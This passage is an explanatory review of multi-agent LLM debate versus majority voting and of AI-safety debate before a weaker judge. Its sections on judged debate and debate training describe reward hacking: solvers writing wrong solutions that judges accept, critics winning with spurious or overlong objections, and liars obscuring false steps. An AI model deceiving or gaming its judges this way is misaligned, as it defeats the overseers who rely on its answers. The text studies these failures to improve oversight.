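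The content of the personas may not matter much. Chan and colleagues' prompt for the general public describes someone "looking for updates on the investigation", and the news author has to check consistency with "the original article". Neither fits a question about stress. If such roles still help, they probably do so by making the agents answer differently rather than by giving them expertise.

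## Whether debate does better than a vote

In the 2023 experiments, debate scored a few points higher than a majority vote. Later researchers repeated the comparison with more tasks and newer models, and mostly found that a vote does about as well as debate, and sometimes much better.

### Seven benchmarks

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave each question to five copies of a model and compared a majority vote on their first answers with a vote after they had debated. They count rounds from the first exchange, so each copy can revise its answer twice in a two-round debate. The debate takes 15 calls to the model, compared with five for the vote alone.

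The main models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, small open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and picking the more helpful or harmless of two texts.

| Accuracy | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one agent | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
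|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Average of the other five | 67.2% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 57.4% | 64.7% | 66.1% |
| Average of all seven | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |

The vote led by about three points on average with both models. But with Qwen, the whole lead came from mathematics, and debate was 1.3 points ahead on the other five benchmarks. With Llama, the vote was also ahead on those five, by 1.4 points. Differences this small on about 1,300 questions could easily be due to chance.

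The difference in arithmetic can't be due to chance. Five Qwen agents got 99 of 100 problems right by voting, 76 after two rounds of debate and 67 after three. Debating made them less accurate than a single agent. One possible cause is that Choi and colleagues capped each reply at 512 tokens, so an agent that discussed everyone's solutions first may have run out of space before finishing its own. If that happened often, a higher cap would reduce the vote's lead.

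The method of extracting answers can even reverse the result. Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, because a program can mark a correct answer wrong if it can't find the answer in the text. With this format, a vote among Qwen agents beat debate on school mathematics, 94.0% to 88.7%. With the extraction method from the 2023 debate experiment, debate beat the vote, 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from agents copying each other's formatting.

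Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the best debate scored 94.0% on school mathematics and the vote scored 94.3%, and the two tied on a test of everyday reasoning. With three copies of GPT-4, a two-round debate stayed within about one point of the vote on four benchmarks. On one of these, arithmetic, the vote was already right 99.7% of the time, so debate could hardly improve on it.

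### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five agents answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68.$$

The vote adds eight points without any agent learning anything. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, so voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model has a common misconception. With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority if it is the most frequent.

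The gain also depends on the agents making different mistakes. If all five always gave the same answer, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as for a single agent.

### Debate as a fair game

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. It chooses its answers at random in these proportions. After each round, it reads the answers of the whole group, its own included, and adds one to an answer's weight each time the answer appears. Its belief in the right answer is then

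$$p_t = \frac{w_{t-1} + c_t}{W_{t-1} + N},$$

where $w_{t-1}$ is the old weight on the right answer, $W_{t-1}$ is the old total weight, and $c_t$ is the number of right answers among the $N$ that the agent reads.

Take five agents that each begin with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, a belief of 60%. On average, three of the five answers are right, so an agent can expect its new belief to be

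$$\frac{3+3}{5+5} = 60\%,$$

which is where it began. In any one debate, four answers might be right and raise the belief to 70%, or two might be right and lower it to 50%, but the gains and losses balance out. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since it goes up and down but the expected amount after the next bet is always the current amount.

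This is a result about single agents, so it doesn't immediately tell us what happens to a vote taken after the debate. In the example, that is easy to work out:

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Every agent's belief after reading them | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
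| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 66.7% for a vote after debate, slightly less than the 68.3% for a vote without it. All the agents read the same answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all. Their mistakes are then no longer independent, and the second vote is less able to correct them than the first vote was.

### Reasons and unequal partners

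The theory assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, but real debaters read each other's working. Counting answers can't explain the 2023 debate in which three agents started with different wrong sums and all reached the right one. Reasons should matter most when a solution is much easier to check than to find.

The second assumption is that the agents are equally well informed. This fails when a strong model debates a weak one, or when the agents have read different documents. But unequal knowledge alone doesn't raise the agents' average accuracy. Suppose one agent has weights of 9 to 1 for the right answer and another has 5 to 5. If each counts its own answer and the other's, the first agent's expected accuracy falls from 90% to 86.7% and the second's rises from 50% to 53.3%, so their average stays at 70%. For the average to rise, the better-informed agent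 has to be harder to sway. If its weights were 18 to 2, its accuracy would fall only to about 88%, and the average would rise to nearly 71%.

Choi and colleagues tested the theory by tracking the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds. In most cases it stayed nearly constant, as it should for a martingale. Qwen's accuracy in medicine, for example, began and ended at 80.2%. But its accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

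The tracking also seems to begin after the first exchange, which would leave out the largest change. A Qwen agent working alone got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right, but average accuracy in the first tracked round was 54.0%. The martingale is a useful explanation of why debate shouldn't be expected to help by default, but it doesn't explain why debate lowered accuracy so much in arithmetic.

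### Giving up a right answer

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, looked at which answers the agents changed. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with three copies of one model and others mixed. Each group answered 100 questions per benchmark, and the researchers repeated this five times.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups were less accurate after two rounds of debate than a vote on their first answers. Seven groups were less accurate on the exam questions of MMLU, and four on the school mathematics of GSM8K. Many of the changes were no larger than their standard errors, but one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28% on MMLU, the largest fall.

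Across all the debates, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like peer pressure, but it could also be a sensible response to evidence. An agent that disagrees with two equally good agents is probably the one that is wrong, and if it always gives way, it will sometimes drop a right answer. The agents may be right to respond to disagreement but give it too much weight.

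Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents less agreeable by telling them they would receive a payoff only for a correct answer. This didn't help, and in many cases the agents abandoned right answers more often.

Debate probably helps more with questions where agents can point out a definite error, as in a sum, than with questions where several answers are defensible. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can argue well for either, so reading an argument does little to show which is correct. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Choi and colleagues' tests Qwen did better with debate than with voting on CommonsenseQA and worse in mathematics.

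### Better agents, worse votes

Agents in a debate see other answers and also get another attempt at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effects of these two features. Each team consisted of ten copies of one small open model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B). In one condition, agents read the answers of the other nine agents before each of two revisions. In the other, each agent revised its own answer alone. Both conditions ended with a vote.

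The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of the school mathematics benchmark with large and unusual numbers, and from five difficult subjects in MMLU, including college physics and accounting.

| Accuracy in the last round | Average agent, revising alone | Average agent, debating | Vote, revising alone | Vote, debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 54.0% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
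| Llama, mathematics | 32.2% | 36.9% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Ministral, mathematics | 37.3% | 14.4% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen, exam questions | 62.2% | 59.9% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama, exam questions | 42.4% | 43.8% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral, exam questions | 63.5% | 59.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Debate raised the average Llama agent's mathematics score from 32.2% to 36.9%, but the team's vote got slightly worse. Voting added 8.8 points for agents that had worked alone and only 2.4 for agents that had debated. The pattern was the same for Qwen. The debaters had become more alike, so fewer of their mistakes cancelled out. The differences between the two votes for Llama are small enough to be chance, but voting added less after debate in five of the six rows.

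Debate increased agreement even where it reduced accuracy. On the exam questions, 90.1% of the Qwen agents backed their team's most common answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but the debating teams were right less often. A user who judged reliability by how much the agents agreed would therefore trust the less accurate method more.

Debate also used more tokens. A Qwen team used about 18,200 tokens per mathematics problem when its agents debated and 5,400 when they revised alone. Nearly all of the extra tokens came from reading each other's responses. Having each agent read two others instead of nine would reduce token use, but it did little to preserve independence. In mathematics, agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 69.4% of the time when they read two others and 73.4% when they read nine. These rates include changes to a correct answer,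 so they overstate how often conformity did harm.

In a third condition, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems. Qwen's vote then reached 63.2% in mathematics, higher than after a real debate about the problem. This is a poor result for debate, although Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the unrelated solutions may have shown useful arithmetic steps or formatting.

In mathematics, Ministral agents gave up a right answer 70% of the time. This is the most extreme result but also the least trustworthy, because replies were limited to 350 tokens and some of the apparent changes of answer may be replies that were cut off. On the exam questions, 82% of Ministral's replies under the same limit had no valid answer, so the researchers raised it to 1,024 tokens, but they kept it at 350 for mathematics.

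After the Qwen agents debated the exam questions, at least one of the ten had the right answer 74.3% of the time, but the vote was right only 60.7% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna count the difference as correct knowledge that the team threw away, but some of the right answers that lost the vote were probably lucky guesses. The questions have four options, so ten agents guessing at random would include the right answer $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$ of the time.

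### Mixing different models

Combining different models is an obvious remedy if copies of one model make the same mistakes. Choi and colleagues tested mixed groups, but their agents were all Qwen2.5-7B with different personas, such as a mathematician, a lawyer and a doctor, so the test doesn't settle whether combining models works. Two-round debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote, but only 80.3% on school mathematics, compared with 93.7% for the vote.

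Wynn and colleagues did combine different models. Their group with one agent of each kind gives some support to mixing:

| | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | GPT-4o-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6% | 65.4% | 74.8% |
| MMLU | 57.8% | 63.4% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K | 86.8% | 90.2% | 93.2% |

Debate improved two of the three results, but GPT-4o-mini did better alone on all three, so there was no reason to add the other models to it. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated with just one weaker model, accuracy fell during debate in five of the six comparisons, though by no more than 2.2 points.

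Mixing different models is more promising when they are about equally good and make different mistakes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, describe an earlier round-table study in which combining models from different families brought the largest gain, while debate among copies of the same model was ineffective. But they also cite evidence that different models share many mistakes. Among 71 models, two that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. The overlap was larger when both models were accurate, and those are the models one would most want to combine.

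### Protecting right answers

Another remedy suggested by the martingale is to make right answers harder to abandon than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tried this with a program that used an answer key to stop agents from changing a right answer once they had given it. Qwen's average over the seven benchmarks rose to about 83%, compared with 76.9% for a vote.

This shows how much debate could gain if agents never gave up a right answer, but the estimate is generous because an agent that guesses right by luck also keeps its answer, and extra rounds give the others more chances to guess. On the benchmark with only two options, one version of this debate improved from 63.3% after two rounds to 66.0% after five, even though ordinary debate there did no better than chance.

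The right answer isn't available when a system is in real use, so Choi and colleagues used the majority's answer as a substitute. In one version, an agent that agreed with the majority kept its answer. In the other, each agent had a 30% chance of switching to the majority's answer and otherwise answered again. Both versions improved on ordinary debate, with average accuracy of about 74–76%, but neither beat a simple vote. Both also favor the majority's answer whether or not it is right.

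Developers can also drop the requirement to agree, as ChatEval did in 2023, or tell agents to be critical. That instruction alone may have little effect. Bertalanič and Fortuna's prompt warned agents that their colleagues might be wrong, but most teams still moved towards agreement.

### Debate with the models of 2026

Most of these results come from small open models released in 2024 or earlier, which many developers would no longer choose for difficult work. It isn't clear whether larger models are more independent. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which independence grew with model size. But in a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-32B, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents adopted the most common answer 95.4% of the time, more often than with any smaller model they tested.

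*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used much newer models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling from Thinking Machines. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, which have no agreed right answer. With each reply, an agent privately recorded which answer it now favoured and how far it agreed with the message it had just read. This let Qian compare what agents wrote to each other with whether they changed their answers.

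The tone of the debate depended heavily on the prompt. Agents prompted to seek common ground strongly agreed with their partner in 71–96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10–19% when prompted to test every position. Mixed groups expressed more disagreement than copies of one model. But in every type of group, agents' final answer matched their first in at least 92% of cases.

In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra, under the more hostile prompt, attacked two of Inkling's reasons, including its claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote its explanation, but had no reason to change its answer. Debates like this make the 92% less impressive, because two agents that agree from the start are unlikely to change their answers.

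Qian's follow-up experiment addresses some of this doubt. One agent in a mixed pair was secretly told to oppose the main conclusion of its partner's message. The partner then expressed much more disagreement, but changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Agents that conceded often changed their answer too, so they weren't simply ignoring what they read.

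These agents seem far more stubborn than the ones that gave up right answers in 2025. The newer models may be steadier, but agents also have less reason to change their answers to a survey question, because nobody can prove them wrong. Qian didn't measure accuracy or compare debate with a vote, so we can't tell from the study whether this stubbornness is good. If it carries over to factual questions, debate would do both less harm and less good than it did with the small models.

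Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of different personalities, because agents with the same prompt and knowledge seldom have anything new to tell each other. This is plausible, and it would break the theory's assumption that all agents are equally well informed, but Qian did not test it.

### Other uses for the same computation

The strongest recent claim for groups of agents is in the title of a 2026 paper by Wunderlich and colleagues, *Multi-agent reasoning improves compute efficiency*. Qian cites it as evidence that debate or other ways of combining answers do better at some computing budgets, while voting on independent answers does better at others. Pavlíček and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study. In that study, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting with equal computation, estimated from running time, but the difference was within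 the margin of uncertainty. Using a better model helped more, since every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than one step-by-step answer from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family.

Debate may therefore be worth using in some settings, but a gain of 1.3 points is small given the added complexity. A developer who can afford the larger model should probably try that first.

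A larger model isn't always a better use of computation, though. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues tested several ways of using computation on 300 real claims from fact-checking organisations. They used four open models from three families, and every procedure received the same prepared evidence for a claim and could not search for more. A single judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims. A judge from the same family with 27 billion parameters was right on 156, mainly because it declined to decide far more often.

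They also tested a procedure with several roles, which they call a Tribunal. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings backed by quotations, and ordinary program code checks that the quotations appear in the evidence. An auditor then reads each quotation without seeing who proposed it or which side it was meant to support. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor interprets the quotation the same way as its proposer, and works out the verdict from the accepted findings.

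| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 |
| Majority vote of five readings by the 9B judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 153–164 |
| 9B judge, with the Tribunal's verdict replacing its own whenever the Tribunal decided | 195 |

The vote and the combined procedure used similar resources, and their results differed by one claim. The Tribunal alone did worse because it abstained on almost half of the claims. Using a larger auditor, or one from a different model family, didn't make its verdicts more reliable, which gives a little less reason to hope that mixing models will remove shared mistakes.

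The Tribunal's agents don't read each other's arguments and revise, so it isn't a debate in the 2023 sense. It avoids several of the problems above by hiding the other agents' views from the auditor and using code for the final count. Even so, the extra roles made it no more accurate than asking the same model five times with the evidence in a different order.

They did produce a list of quotations that support the verdict, which a vote does not. A fact-checker who has to defend a ruling might reasonably prefer the Tribunal for this reason, even if five independent readings are right just as often.

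## Debate before a judge

AI safety researchers also use "debate" to mean a contest in which two agents argue for opposing answers and a judge, who knows less or reasons less well than they do, decides between them. The aim is for the judge to pick the right answer, and the agents do not need to agree.

The idea of debate before a judge comes from a problem with training. Developers train models partly by having people rate the models' answers. If a rater can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both. The problem gets worse as models take on work that few people can check.

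### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the rater a second AI system to point out the flaws of the first. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both agents to win this zero-sum game.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has to weigh only the line of argument that the agents chose to contest, not everything one could say about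 the two places.

The reasoning behind the proposal goes roughly like this:

1. A judge who can't assess a whole argument can still check one small step of it.
2. An argument for a false answer has a false step somewhere.
3. A debater wins by exposing a false step, so each has a reason to find the other's and steer the debate towards it.
4. A liar therefore loses to a good opponent, and the best way to win is to be honest.

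Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test. The first and third premises look especially doubtful. The first fails if people reject a true step because it contradicts what they already believe. The third assumes that the opponent can find the false step, and finding it later turned out to be the main difficulty.

### Counting primes with a liar

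In theory, a judge can settle much harder questions with two opposed debaters than with one adviser. Suppose the judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, and wants to know how many primes lie between 1 and 1,024. The right answer is 172, but an adviser, Alice, claims 173. If she is the only adviser, the judge has to check all 1,024 numbers or take her word for it.

With Bob present, the judge can ask Alice to split her claim in two. She says there are 97 primes from 1 to 512, which is true, and 76 from 513 to 1,024, which is one too many. If the total is false, at least one part must be false, however she splits it. Bob points to the second half, Alice splits it, and they continue this way. After ten rounds only one number is left, perhaps 1,003, and Alice has to claim it is prime. Bob answers that it is 17 × 59. The judge has checked ten sums and one number. Doubling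 the range adds only one round, so a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, far too many to check one by one, would take 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows as the question gets longer. In the table, $H$ is the judge's verdict, $q$ is the question, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every".

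| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P |
| One adviser, who presents evidence $x$ | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| One adviser, and one opponent who replies with $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Two debaters who take many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \ldots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. PSPACE, in the last row, includes problems such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this.

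The comparison is a little unfair to the single adviser, who in the second row only hands over evidence. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a judge who can ask one adviser random questions can also reach PSPACE, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites it to argue for protocols with one adviser. But the theorem's proof turns the problem into algebra, and it's hard to see how to do that for a person's opinion of a holiday plan.

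The result for debate also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and their only experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a particular wrong digit in advance.

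### Stories the judge can't read

By 2024, language models could hold such debates in ordinary English. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text.

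The team compared debate with unaided guessing and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

| Accuracy | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is decent evidence for the 2018 argument, since a persuasive model arguing for a wrong answer misled the judge less when an equally persuasive opponent could reply.

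However, the verified quotations probably mattered a great deal. The team acknowledges that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate in this test was mainly a way to get missing information to the judge.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but is less able to use it. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

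Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat the judge answering alone when the judge couldn't read the article. But on text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged a debate between copies of itself, it did worse than when it answered the question directly.

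Kenton and colleagues point out that outperforming consultancy is easy when the consultant is wrong half the time, so they also looked at cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one. This is probably a good tradeoff for training, because a judge who accepts confident mistakes teaches the model to keep making them.

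### Newer models, and judges with false beliefs

The models in those two studies are now well out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer solved the problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. All three could see the whole problem. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting every solution.

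Debate raised the judge's score by 15.7 points over consultancy when Claude Opus 4.6 debated before Opus 4.5, and by 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated before Gemini 3 Flash. One pair of Qwen models gained 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt, and the other two pairs gained nothing. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but it makes sense, since a critic that is no better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions has little to add.

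Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, so rebuttals may not be worth including in tasks like these.

Two studies tested human judges who started out with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

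In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a consultant.

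The debate figures, which correspond to a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92, are less impressive than they look. Each question had two options, so judges who became confused and started guessing would also have risen from 41% towards 50%, or 46 answers. Only the last seven correct answers can't be explained this way, and a difference of seven could be due to chance. The COVID-19 result doesn't have this problem, because those judges started above 50% and rose further.

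When models were the judges, Carro and colleagues found no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Training models to win debates

All these experiments used already trained models that were instructed to debate, but the 2018 proposal was about training models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on difficult mathematics problems. The model learned to play both a solver and a critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

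When the team trained the solver without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

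of the gap. Two points are a modest gain, but it may matter more that accuracy held up as training went on. Without the true answers, a developer wouldn't know when to stop.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic won with spurious objections. So the conclusion that honest play wins doesn't automatically hold for today's models and judges.

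### When nobody can find the flaw

A more basic objection is that a debater may know an argument contains a false step and still be unable to expose it. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Alice can make her argument without knowing, but Bob has to find a false claim to refute it. If only one is false and he picks at random, he has a 10% chance of finding it, and he has to guess correctly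 again in every later round.

The 2018 theorem avoids this by assuming Bob has unlimited computing power, so he could find the factors. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters then have to write out the entire argument in steps a person could check, which loses much of the advantage of a short debate.

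Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job instead. In a simplified form, a round works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges the last one. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

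In the example, Bob says that the number is almost certainly not prime and gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which one is false, so she will most likely pick a true one and say that 90% is too low. She is right, but Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing from her confusing argument, and Bob doesn't have to find the factor.

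The drawback is that Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument, by giving many of its claims slightly low probabilities. The method therefore needs honest arguments to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and $\rho$ is about $66/17 \approx 4$. If only 50 do, one mistake is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. A mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, because every line has to be right.

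A second assumption is that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim correctly. If either assumption fails, a true argument may lose, but a false one still shouldn't win on average. This is the safer way to fail, though it could rule out a lot of useful work. In the proof, Bob's computation can grow with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims. For ten claims this factor is about a billion, so the method is only realistic when Alice splits her argument into a few parts at a time. The stability condition is also easy to get wrong. Its original definition led to an error in the main theorem, which the paper's July 2026 version corrects.

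Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found a simpler method for the same kind of argument. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims to pursue. If Alice falsely says that most of the 99 studies support the drug and names 66 of them, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Even if Bob doesn't know which claims are false, he can pick one at random and have a 26% chance of choosing a false one.

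If each claim in turn rests on 99 others, three levels deep, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 ($4^3$) chance of reaching a false one in a single debate, so 200 debates would catch Alice about 96% of the time. The team also proves that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Both results are mathematical, and neither paper tests its method on language models.

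### What this means for agents that share an answer

The 88% from the story experiment is not a reason to have several copies of a model discuss a question, because the debaters in that experiment had read something the judge had not. Copies with the same prompt and the same information have no such advantage over each other. In the closest case in the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own copies and did worse than when it answered directly. The 2018 argument doesn't apply either, because it depends on each debater gaining from the other's mistakes, and agents that revise towards a shared answer gain nothing by exposing them.

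For the same reason, the finding that debate rarely beats a majority vote is weak evidence against judged debate. Voting can't supply information that none of the voters has.

Some of the practical lessons probably carry over. A developer could replace several rounds of discussion with one critique from an agent that is better at finding errors than the agent making the decision. The deciding agent would then check each objection. Evidence that a program can verify, such as the marked quotations, should help in both settings.

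It is less clear whether the agents should compete at all. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and gave the judge a consensus. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for the two stronger ones. A consensus may be easier to follow, but the judge then depends on the models having agreed on the right answer. Carro and colleagues had panels of judges discuss a debate. In panels of similar judges, those who were alone or outnumbered gave up correct views more often than they corrected false ones, even though the judges with correct views had been more confident. In panels of different kinds of judges, the pattern was reversed.

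## One agent or several for the same budget

Most debate experiments use questions that a model can answer straight from the prompt. An agent that searches the web, reads company filings or repairs a program has more to do, so it may benefit more from working with other agents. Several agents can look in different places at once, but they must spend part of their effort keeping one another informed.

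Kim and colleagues tried to measure which of these matters more. In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, they ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require tools. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and task prompts. One model was missing from two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, setup and benchmark.

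### Five ways to organise the work

Suppose the task is to find out how a planned merger would affect a company.

- A single agent searches the news, then opens the company's filings, and so on for up to ten steps.
- In an independent team, three agents each research the whole question alone, like people in separate rooms, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A centralised team has the shape of a star. The orchestrator in the middle gives one agent the news, another the filings and a third the effects on daily operations. It checks their reports and can send them out again, for up to five rounds.
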